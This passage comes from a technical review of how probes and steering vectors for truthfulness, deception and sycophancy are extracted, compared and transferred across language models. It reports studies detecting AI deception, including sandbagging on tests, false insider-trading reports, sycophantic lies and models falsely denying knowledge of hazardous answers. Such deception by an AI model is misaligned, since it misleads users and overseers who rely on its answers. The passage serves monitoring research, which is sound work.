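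Low agreement can mean that a single direction doesn't represent the behaviour well, or that there is one direction in a lot of noise. Braun reads low agreement as a sign of the first, and the workshop version of the work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the same interpretation. Suppose half of the pair differences are (2, 0) and half are (0, 2). The behaviour could have two directions, with each pair showing one of them, or it could have one direction, (1, 1), with each pair adding a random error of (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both descriptions fit the same data, in which every pair difference has a cosine of 0.71 with the mean. To decide between them, we would need to know whether the two kinds of pair differ in some recognisable way, such as lies about oneself and lies about the world.

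### Five probes for deception

Different extraction methods also give different directions when the examples are the same. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes for deception on the same contrastive pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two members of each pair contained the same unfinished true statement and differed only in whether the instruction was to be honest or deceptive. Two probes used the mean difference and three used logistic regression. Each probe used either the last token, an average over all tokens, or an average with learned weights.

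On held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples, the choice of method made little difference. Three probes had an AUROC of 1.000, and the other two had 0.996 and 0.948. On role-played scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, the scores ranged from 0.554 to 0.706. Of the two probes that average over all tokens, the mean-difference probe scored 0.654 and the logistic regression probe scored 0.706. Their different scores show that they found different directions, so the training examples were compatible with more than one.

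The gap was wider for steering. Bajwa and Poesio showed the model a transcript, steered it only on that text, and asked whether the assistant in it had been deceptive. They scaled the answers so that 1 was the difference between the answers for honest and deceptive transcripts. At the highest strength, the mean-difference direction moved the answer by 1.53, the direction from the probe with learned weights by 0.56, and the one from the ordinary logistic-regression probe by 0.13. On a second set of transcripts, the logistic-regression direction moved the answer slightly the wrong way. None of the directions changed how deceptive the model's own writing was very much, so the ranking applies more to how the model judges a text than to its own honesty.

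For sycophancy the ranking changed, and the probe with learned weights steered best. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their data explain this result. The sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in the final word, so a plain average over all tokens diluted the difference, while the learned weights concentrated on that word. The comparison also slightly favoured the mean difference, because they had used it to select the layers.

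The extraction method can also affect how traits appear to relate to each other. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for six traits to do with metacognition, roughly a model's assessment of itself and its situation. The six mean differences lay mostly along one line, as if the traits were all the same, apparently because every contrast also involved a modified prompt. The six trained probes were almost perpendicular to each other, with an average cosine of 0.05 in the largest model, which would suggest that the traits are unrelated.

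But the 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing how much each probe changes when it is estimated again. If probe weights are as unstable as in the worst of Said and colleagues' cases, even two probes for the same trait would be nearly perpendicular.

### When different probes give the same scores

Plain cosines can exaggerate the disagreement between probes. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But if the first number in the activations has a variance of 9 and the second, independent of the first, has a variance of 1, both probes' scores depend mostly on the first number and have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. For any two linear probes, the correlation between their scores equals a cosine that weights each direction in activation space by the variance of the activations along it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found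 that this weighted cosine predicts how well a probe works on another dataset far better than the plain cosine does.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared the scores, not the directions, of probes trained with sixteen differently worded prompts about deception. The scores fell into five clusters, and those within one cluster had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The probes in that cluster are close to interchangeable for detecting deception on the texts tested, but this doesn't show that they're interchangeable for steering.

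### Filters and patterns

Sampling error and differences in data preparation explain only some of the disagreement between methods. Even with the same unlimited set of pairs, the mean difference and a good probe would be different directions, because the mean difference measures how the average activations differ, while the probe is fitted to separate the two classes.

Suppose one microphone records a speaker's voice and the hum of a fan, while a second, in the far corner, records only the hum. Subtracting the second recording from the first isolates the voice, so the best filter is (1, −1). But when she speaks louder, only the first recording changes, so the pattern her voice makes in the recordings is (1, 0). The filter gives the second microphone a large weight because its recording helps remove the hum. Someone who wanted to fake the voice would add sound only to the first recording.

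A probe is a filter, and the mean difference is a pattern. This distinction comes from brain imaging, where researchers are also tempted to read a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is. Multiplying a filter by the data's covariance matrix gives the pattern. If the voice has a variance of 1 and the hum a variance of *q*, the covariance matrix of the two recordings has the rows (1 + *q*, *q*) and (*q*, *q*). Multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives the pattern (1, 0), whatever *q* is.

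Sadeghi and Becker apply this to language models. The ideal probe under standard assumptions, the Fisher discriminant, is the direction *w* = Σ⁻¹*v* from the first section, where *v* is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance within each group. Multiplying *w* by the covariance of all the activations gives a multiple of *v*, so with unlimited data we could calculate either direction from the other. Both are uniquely determined by the examples, so a cosine well below 1 between them doesn't mean either is arbitrary.

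Between the two lies a continuous family of directions,

*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹*v*

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a number that the researcher chooses. At λ = 0 this is the Fisher discriminant. As λ grows, Σ matters less and less, and the direction approaches the mean difference. Some λ above 0 is necessary in practice, because with fewer examples than dimensions Σ has no inverse. The table continues the earlier example, in which *v* = (2, 2) and the second number has ten times the variance of the first (10 against 1). The AUROC values assume bell-shaped scores.

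| λ | Direction | Angle to the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.10) | 39° | 0.93 |
| 10 | (1, 0.55) | 16° | 0.86 |
| 100 | (1, 0.92) | 2° | 0.81 |
| No limit | (1, 1) | 0° | 0.80 |

Most methods for training a probe have a setting like λ, which is often left at its default. Two researchers who both report "the logistic-regression direction for honesty" may have different directions simply because they used different settings.

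### Probing and steering at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker measured how well the directions in this family read and steer truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA and measured steering as the change in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the most likely wrong one. For sentiment, they used restaurant-style reviews from Yelp. The model continued the start of a review with "Overall, the experience was", and they measured the change in the odds of positive words relative to negative ones.

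Sadeghi and Becker compared directions after adjusting the strength of each so that they all changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, directions near the best probe had 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect. No direction in the family was clearly better at steering than the mean difference.

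Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.60, not much better than guessing, but it steered Gemma about as strongly as Qwen's mean difference steered Qwen. Testing it only as a probe would have missed this effect.

Sentiment looked different at first, because the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better. But the probes used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, directions near the best probe lost much of their effect. The intermediate direction lost its advantage in Llama and Gemma but kept a 31 percent advantage in Qwen. The exact direction that steers best seems to depend on such details.

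Its position relative to the best probe is far more stable. In the 59 of 60 cases mentioned in the first section, it lay nearer the mean difference than the best probe did, although in four of these the ranges of near-best directions overlapped. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't make the model more truthful. The pattern also held in the four cases where Sadeghi and Becker could produce the same side effect by rotating the activations towards a direction instead of adding it.

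Most of the steering results can be predicted from one assumption, that a push works only through its component along the mean difference. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 across the family. On this account, the best probes steer truthfulness weakly because only a small part of each lies along the mean difference. The predicted effects were too small for Gemma, where much of the mean difference seems to contribute to neither reading nor steering.

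These results don't rule out an equally effective steering direction outside the family, since the search covered only one path through a space of thousands of dimensions.

### Carrying directions to another model

If an honesty direction were an accident of one model's training, we wouldn't expect it to mean anything in another model. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for all six ordered pairs of their models. A direction can't be copied directly because the models have different coordinates and different numbers of dimensions, so they ran the same neutral texts through both models in each pair and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They didn't use the examples of truthfulness or sentiment to fit the map.

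Suppose the matrix *M* maps Llama activations to Qwen activations. Adding *v* in Llama then corresponds to adding *Mv* in Qwen, so the steering vector *v* transfers as *Mv*. Transferring a probe *w* from Llama to Qwen requires a second matrix, *N*, which maps Qwen activations back to Llama. Applying *w* to the mapped activation gives the same score as applying *N*ᵀ*w* directly in Qwen, so the probe transfers as *N*ᵀ*w*. Using the steering vector rule on a probe failed badly whenever Gemma was the target.

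The table compares each carried direction with the target model's own. For probes, it gives the carried direction's AUROC above 0.5 as a share of the own direction's, and for steering vectors, it gives the same share for the steering effect. The third trait is whether the model can answer a factual question correctly in any of six attempts. Steering towards "unknown" makes the model say "I don't know" more often.

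| Trait | Probing performance kept | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| "Unknown" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment, the probe kept more than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 cases. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because AUROC has a ceiling. A probe with an AUROC near 1 can lose a third of the distance between the groups and still keep about 85 percent of the amount by which its AUROC exceeds chance. Measured by the distance between the groups, the carried probes kept 65 to 79 percent and did better than the steering vectors in 9 cases. Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truth and sentiment much less well than neutral text. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

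A steering vector transferred from another model could work without resembling the target model's own vector. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen to Gemma, the vectors had about 70 percent of the effect of Gemma's mean difference, although their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02. They think most of the length of Gemma's vector is unrelated to sentiment. This is more convincing evidence of nearly inert components than the experiments with random vectors, because here the component is part of the mean difference that researchers actually use.

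How well the directions transfer between models is good evidence that they aren't just accidents of one training run, since three companies trained the models separately. The maps came from neutral text, so they could carry over a truthfulness direction only if truthfulness had a similar relation to everything else in both models. The twelve cases aren't independent confirmations, though, because they all involve the same three models, which probably learned from much of the same text.

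Transfer between models is much weaker evidence that a direction is unique. If ten different vectors made Llama more truthful, the same map might carry all ten to Qwen, and they might all work there. Transfer also doesn't show that a direction represents the trait it is named after. A teacher who ranks pupils by shoe size could find that the ranking predicts reading ability at a second school too, because at both schools older children have bigger feet and read better.

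The models also agree partly because the researchers treated them alike. Two schools that give the same six tests and apply varimax will both report verbal and mathematical ability, whatever the true axes are. Sadeghi and Becker calculated the source and target directions from the same TruthfulQA questions, so if the true answers in that set tend to be more cautious or longer, both directions will include caution or length, which will transfer along with truth. A harder test would be to compare a direction calculated from TruthfulQA in one model with a direction that another researcher calculated from entirely different examples in the second model.

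## Do language models have one honesty direction or several?

Researchers who train probes on different kinds of truth or lying often get nearly perpendicular directions, and many of these probes fail on examples unlike those they were trained on. Some researchers have concluded that models have several separate notions of truth. The best evidence suggests that some kinds of truth share most of their directions and others share few. But it is easy to misinterpret a probe's results on new kinds of examples, whether it succeeds or fails.

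### One notion of truth or several

Early probing work supported a single direction. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found evidence that large enough models represent the truth of statements linearly, so one direction can separate true statements from false ones.

A model could plausibly learn such a direction because it helps predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small one-layer model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. In such text, tracking whether the statements so far have been accurate helps the model predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line. If large models learn in the same way, kinds of truth that rarely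 occur together in text would be less likely to share a direction.

Researchers soon found that probes trained on a single dataset transfer badly to others. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA. It classified 82 percent of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged only 54 percent on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unseen tasks to about 70 percent, which they took as support for a universal direction. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues concluded from failed transfer that models instead encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

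Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, made the most detailed case for several directions. They trained probes to tell whether a model's answer was correct, using seven sets of questions on subjects such as general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. A probe trained on six of the sets did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself, and so did the best weighted sum of the six separate probes. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower cosines in five models. No cosine between directions from three different tests was above 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

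Some of these studies measure different things. Marks and Tegmark's directions concern statements the model reads, while Azizian and colleagues' concern answers it has just given. A model could represent that someone else's statement is false without representing that its own answer is wrong.

Whether a truth probe generalizes to negated statements also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on statements containing "not". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was about 0, meaning the probe almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

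Bürger and colleagues had explained this failure with two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence is negative. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the reversing direction accounts for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, compared with 10 percent for the general one. The two are equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction dominates in later layers. A researcher can therefore find one truth direction or two in the same model, depending on the layer.

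### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that language models have both directions that work for every kind of truth and directions that work for only one kind or a few. To test this, the researchers collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the ring to Mordor) and ethical. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

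They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again after a user with expert credentials had proposed an answer. If the model gave up its own answer for the user's, they counted this as a lie. They matched each lie with a case in which the same expert proposed the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

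The prompts for expectation-inverted lying paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement counts as the lie here because the user expects a false one.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of example. Probes for each of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe for expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it ranked 72 percent of pairs of examples the wrong way round.

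Part of that reversal comes from the unusual labels, which trained this probe to score false statements as honest. If the labels were the only difference, though, the ordinary truth probes would also score well below 0.5 on expectation-inverted lying, but they score about 0.55.

A probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on a single kind. The researchers concluded that a general direction exists and that training on a single kind had failed to find it.

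### When a probe fails to transfer

A probe's poor transfer to other kinds of lies doesn't show that a general honesty direction is missing. Suppose deception always raises the first number in an activation, and in role-plays it also raises the second, because liars there speak more dramatically. A probe trained on role-plays may give most of its weight to the second number. It will then fail on other lies, even though the first number alone would have worked.

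Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found what looks like a case of this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), where its AUROC was 0.606. They then restricted the probe to about 14 of the 100 main directions of variation in the role-play data and retrained it on the same role-plays. Its AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832, close to the 0.869 of a probe trained on sandbagging. On false reports about insider trading, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929.

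Yoo and Skapars chose those directions using labelled examples of the lies they wanted to detect, although they tested the probe on different examples. So a transferable direction existed, but the role-plays alone didn't reveal it. They also had a language model choose directions based on the role-play examples at each direction's extremes, without any examples of the other lies. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 for insider trading, but only to 0.662 for sandbagging.

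### When one probe works for everything

Joint training can succeed even when a model has no shared truth direction, so its success is limited evidence for one. Suppose the first number in an activation rises with the truth of historical statements and doesn't vary for arithmetic, while the second rises with the truth of arithmetic statements and doesn't vary for history. The probe (1, 0) works only for history and (0, 1) only for arithmetic. Their sum, (1, 1), works for both, although separate numbers represent the two kinds of truth.

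This may be what happened in Azizian and colleagues' data, where a probe trained on all seven sets of questions performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. A better test is whether a joint probe works on a kind of truth missing from its training data. Liu and colleagues' probe did so moderately well, but Azizian and colleagues' did not. The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was trained on examples of every kind, so its success on the two kinds of lying could come from such a sum. That would not explain the good transfer among the five kinds of truth, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind.

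A probe trained on one kind of lie can transfer well to others because it detects something other than lying. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about one of three subjects and tested them on the other two. All six tests gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000. But the lies all came from the same role-play prompt, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the prompt.

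### The covariance-weighted cosine

In the truthfulness spectrum study, the plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. A better comparison is the covariance-weighted cosine, which the previous section described as the correlation between two probes' scores. For probes *u* and *w* it is

cos_Σ(*u*, *w*) = *u*ᵀΣ*w* / (√(*u*ᵀΣ*u*) × √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*))

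where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations in the test data.

Suppose true and false statements in the test data differ by 4, on average, in the first number, which has a variance of 1 within each group. They don't differ in the second number, and the two numbers vary independently. The best probe for these data is (1, 0). A probe from another dataset is (1, 3). The plain cosine between them is 1/√10, or 0.32, but how well the second probe works depends on how much the second number varies:

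| Variance of the second number | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine | AUROC of (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

The weight of 3 makes no difference if the second number hardly varies, but it adds a lot of noise to the score if that number varies a lot. Most of the 8,192 dimensions in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly vary, but the plain cosine counts all dimensions equally.

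Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted the AUROC after transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports an R² of at least 0.93 for the weighted cosine in other models, layers and subjects. In one of these comparisons, the plain cosine had an R² of 0.06.

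They also worked out why the relationship is so close. Let *s* be the difference between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread within each group. If the scores are bell-shaped and the groups are equally large, then

AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2)

weighted cosine ≈ *s*/√(4 + *s*²)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The second formula assumes that the test data's own probe separates the groups almost perfectly. When *s* is 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the weighted cosine is 0.45. When *s* is 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both flatten out as *s* grows, so a plot of one against the other is nearly straight.

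This also makes the 0.98 less informative. If the test data's own probe is almost perfect, its scores nearly match the true-or-false labels. The weighted cosine then measures how closely the other probe's scores follow those labels, which is nearly the same as measuring transfer. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) checked this with their own probes in *The Geometry of Lies*. The weighted cosine had an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the plain cosine, but the direct correlation between scores and labels had a higher R² of 0.93.

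The weighted cosine is therefore good evidence against inferring separate notions of truth from low plain cosines, an inference that Azizian and colleagues relied on in part. It doesn't explain why sycophantic lying differs from the rest. It also works less well for mean differences, for which Ying and colleagues found an R² of 0.79.

### Removing truth directions one at a time

The truthfulness spectrum paper separates general directions from specific ones by training a probe on all kinds of truth and lying, removing the probe's direction from every activation, training another probe on what remains, and repeating this. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each worked across the different kinds. The first correctly classified 85 percent of logical statements and all of the insider-trading examples.

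They then removed further directions that only some kinds share. After that, they could still train a probe that worked well on one kind, but most of these probes performed close to chance on the others. So the activations contain information about truth that is specific to one kind, even where an ordinary probe for that kind transfers well.

However, one difference between true and false can yield several perpendicular probes, so finding five perpendicular directions doesn't show that a model has five representations of truth. Take the earlier example in which the mean difference is (2, 2), the second number has ten times the variance of the first, and the best probe is (1, 0.1). Removing the probe's direction reduces the length of the mean difference from 2.8 to 1.8, so a second, perpendicular probe still has an AUROC of 0.66. If we remove the direction of the mean difference instead, the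 two groups have the same average and a linear probe can no longer separate them. The researchers note that their procedure isn't ideal for erasing a concept and say they chose it because it produces several accurate directions.

In a second experiment they used LEACE, a method that removes all the information about a trait that a linear probe could use, while changing the activations as little as possible. They erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes. The AUROC for the erased kind fell to about 0.5, and probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data. But these probes now transferred to some kinds and failed completely on others, depending on which kind was erased.

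This uneven pattern suggests that the kinds of truth have partly overlapping sets of directions. When the researchers fitted a model to the results, it assigned most of the capacity to sets shared by three to six kinds. The fit penalised the total number of dimensions, so one dimension shared by five kinds incurred a smaller penalty than five separate ones. Like varimax, the fit is biased toward a particular kind of simple solution, so the exact sizes of these sets are less certain than the overlap.

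### Changes after post-training

The relation between sycophancy and other kinds of truth also depends on post-training, which turns a base model that only predicts text into a chat assistant. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama's 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

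The researchers suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their only evidence is that the separation and the increase in sycophancy occur together. In two pairs of Qwen models, the separation appeared only with a stronger regularisation setting, which also moves the probe towards the mean difference.

### Steering with general and specific directions

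A direction that detects every kind of truth may still have little to do with how the model produces its answers. To test this, the same researchers steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. For each question they measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average. Steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07, because it made both answers more likely and helped the wrong one more.

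These effects are small, raising the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent or lowering them by about 7 percent. The comparison also favoured the specific directions, because the questions tested factual knowledge, which most of those directions came from, while the general direction included sycophancy too. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. All of the directions were probe directions, which often steer less well than mean differences.

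The general direction may be a sum of specific ones, as (1, 1) was for history and arithmetic, and the model may use only the specific ones. The result fits this possibility, which the researchers themselves suggest. In that case, a general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

### Probes for particular kinds of deception

If lies differ this much, it might be better to build a separate probe for each kind. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained 2,000 deception probes, mostly to test which design choices matter. Each probe compared activations on the same factual statements after an honest and a dishonest instruction. In Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, the choice of facts for 2.5 percent and the layer for 2.7 percent. The instructions' share was almost the same in Llama-3.3-70B. These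 shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice, and in Gemma they tried only three layers.

Each of the sixteen prompts mentioned in the previous section describes one kind of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment or lying under pressure. The researchers tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive replies.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
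| General honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Choosing the best of 16 probes after seeing the results would raise the average even if the probes differed only by luck. Two checks suggest that they differ by more than luck. The probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. The researchers also generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the probe for that kind was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 by chance.

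But in the other eight cases it wasn't, and for several kinds of deception many of the probes did well. The researchers think this is because the different kinds share an intention to deceive, in addition to whatever is specific to each. The targeted probes also did much worse than probes trained on the test datasets themselves, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Naming the kind of deception in the instructions evidently captures only part of the difference between honest and deceptive replies.

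### Lies with the same words as honest answers

Al Zami and colleagues built two directions without using any labelled lies. For the persona direction, they had a model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker, and took the mean difference. They added ten characters to an existing set. Each of the ten either knows an answer or doesn't, and either admits or denies this. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the direction from the extended set had an average AUROC of 0.916 across six datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others, but in Qwen2.5-72B it averaged only 0.453.

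One of the datasets is especially hard for ordinary probes. It contains cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests show that it does know. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that logistic-regression probes had an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.14 on these lies in Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on part of the same dataset, using the activations at a follow-up question, reached about 0.95. In Llama, Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at two layers and got 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

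The extended persona direction scored 0.912 on this dataset, but the wording of the replies could explain that. The model denies knowing the answer in 125 of the 139 lies, but in only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Classifying replies by that denial alone, without reading any activations, scores 0.916. The middle 95 percent of scores from 1,000 random directions extended up to 0.926.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The persona direction's AUROC fell to 0.721, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733, so it had mostly been detecting how a denial is worded.

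The knowledge direction is meant to avoid this problem. It comes from 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, with the same denials after every question, so the mean difference between the two groups can't come from the words of the reply. The table compares both directions on lies and honest denials with matching wording.

| Model | Extended persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper end of random range |
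|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat random directions in Llama and Mistral, and narrowly in Qwen. The result for Gemma is based on only 34 lies. Even when the replies are identical, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, which may be why random directions do so well. The knowledge direction could also reflect these differences between the questions instead of what the model knows.

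This kind of lie requires the model both to know the answer and to deny knowing it, and the persona and knowledge directions seem to respond to different parts of this combination. Adding the two gave an AUROC of 0.909 on the whole dataset and 0.787 on the identical replies in Llama. A single kind of lie may therefore involve several directions, none of which represents lying on its own.

### A broad factor and its facets

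Psychologists face a similar choice with Honesty-Humility. They can treat it as one broad trait or as its four narrower ones, called facets. Suppose each facet score has a variance of 1 and every two facets correlate at *r*. The correlation between one facet and the sum of all four is then

√((1 + 3*r*)/4)

If *r* is 0.5, each facet's correlation with the sum is 0.79. If *r* is 0, the correlation is still 0.5, because the sum includes the facet itself. A broad score can therefore correlate with every facet even if the facets are unrelated. Similarly, a joint probe can work on kinds of truth that have nothing in common.

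A better test is to correlate the facet with the sum of the other three. That correlation is 0.61 if *r* is 0.5, and 0 if the facets are unrelated. By that standard, the five kinds of truth in Llama look like facets of one broad trait, since a probe for any of them works on the others. Sycophantic lying looks more like a separate trait.

When facets overlap, researchers can divide what they share in more than one way. For example, sincerity and fairness might have perpendicular directions of equal length, *a* and *b*. A researcher who removes the general direction first will report *a* + *b* as general honesty and *a* − *b* as what distinguishes the two facets, while one who starts with the facets will report *a* and *b*. Both descriptions cover the same plane. Similarly, the same test scores can be described by verbal and mathematical ability, or by general intelligence and a leaning towards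 words. The truthfulness spectrum researchers removed the general directions first and found their specific directions in what was left, so a different order would have given different specific directions.

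## Do directions with the same name capture the same trait?

Directions with the same name often come from different contrasts, and two directions called "truth" can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Researchers also give different names, such as "honesty" and "deception", to directions from almost the same contrast. Psychologists found both problems in questionnaires long ago.

### The jingle and jangle fallacies

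In 1904, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, the mistake of taking two things to be the same because they share a name. In 1927, Truman Kelley described the jangle fallacy, the mistake of taking two things to be different because their names differ. His example, according to *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, was "intelligence" and "achievement".

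Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give examples from personality questionnaires of one name being used for different traits and of different names being used for the same trait. One measure of "orderliness" includes the statement "I do unexpected things", and another includes "I can never find anything". Someone with a tidy desk may still enjoy surprises, so the two measures could rank people quite differently. Conversely, "I finish whatever I begin" would fit a questionnaire for either grit or conscientiousness.

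*Beyond redundancy* points out that psychologists pay more attention to jangle fallacies than to jingle fallacies, because standard tools can test whether two measures are redundant. For honesty directions, the jingle fallacy is probably the bigger risk, since many different experiments use the same few names.

### Finding both among personality scales

Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, automated the search for both fallacies. They used text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They took a public collection of 4,452 questionnaire statements grouped into 459 scales, averaged the embeddings of each scale's statements, embedded each scale's name separately, and compared scales by cosine similarity. Two scales with similar names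 but dissimilar statements are a possible jingle fallacy, and two with dissimilar names but similar statements are a possible jangle fallacy.

The method needs thresholds for "similar" and "dissimilar", which Wulff and Mata based on a guess that the collection covers between 5 and 100 distinct traits. If there were five equally common traits, four out of five random pairs of scales would measure different ones, so they treated the least similar 80 percent of pairs as different. If there were 100, one pair in a hundred would measure the same trait, so they treated the most similar 1 percent as the same. For the statements, this gave cosine thresholds of 0.37 for "dissimilar" and 0.64 for "similar". They call the choice of thresholds arbitrary but principled, and it affects the number of suspected fallacies.

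They found 340 possible jingle fallacies and 164 possible jangle fallacies. Only about 6 percent of the jingle cases involved exactly the same trait name, and most of the rest involved near-synonyms, such as "friendliness" and "amiability". In one same-name case, two "orderliness" scales had a cosine of only 0.3, because one is about cleanliness and the other about routine. Many of the jangle cases arose because scales with different names reuse the same statements. For example, a "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale share seven statements.

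Renaming the scales with 68 names instead of 277 cut the number of suspected fallacies by more than half, but nearly all that remained were jingle fallacies, in which different things share a name. Naming the directions in the previous section involves the same trade-off between broad and narrow names. Calling them all "truth" risks grouping directions that capture different things, while naming each one separately risks giving several names to the same thing.

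The embeddings predicted the correlations between scales fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.63 between predicted and observed values on data not used in training. But they predicted the size of each correlation, not its sign, so they can't distinguish a scale from its opposite. They also compare what the statements mean, which may differ from how people behave. *What are we really measuring?* warns that statements can group together because they use similar words, even when the psychology behind them differs. Contrastive prompts carry the same risk, since the activations also depend on the prompts' wording.

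### Five meanings of honesty

Suppose a traveller asks at a station when the last train leaves, and the correct answer is 11:10. One clerk trusts an old timetable and mumbles that it might be 10:40. A second clerk knows the right time but wants the traveller to go away, and says warmly, "To be completely honest with you, it's 10:40." The first clerk is sincerely mistaken and the second is lying, although both give the same wrong time.

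A third clerk also wants the traveller gone, but cheerfully says there is a train at 10:40. This is true, and the clerk hopes the traveller will assume it is the last one. The table applies five meanings researchers can intend when they call a direction "honesty" or "truth".

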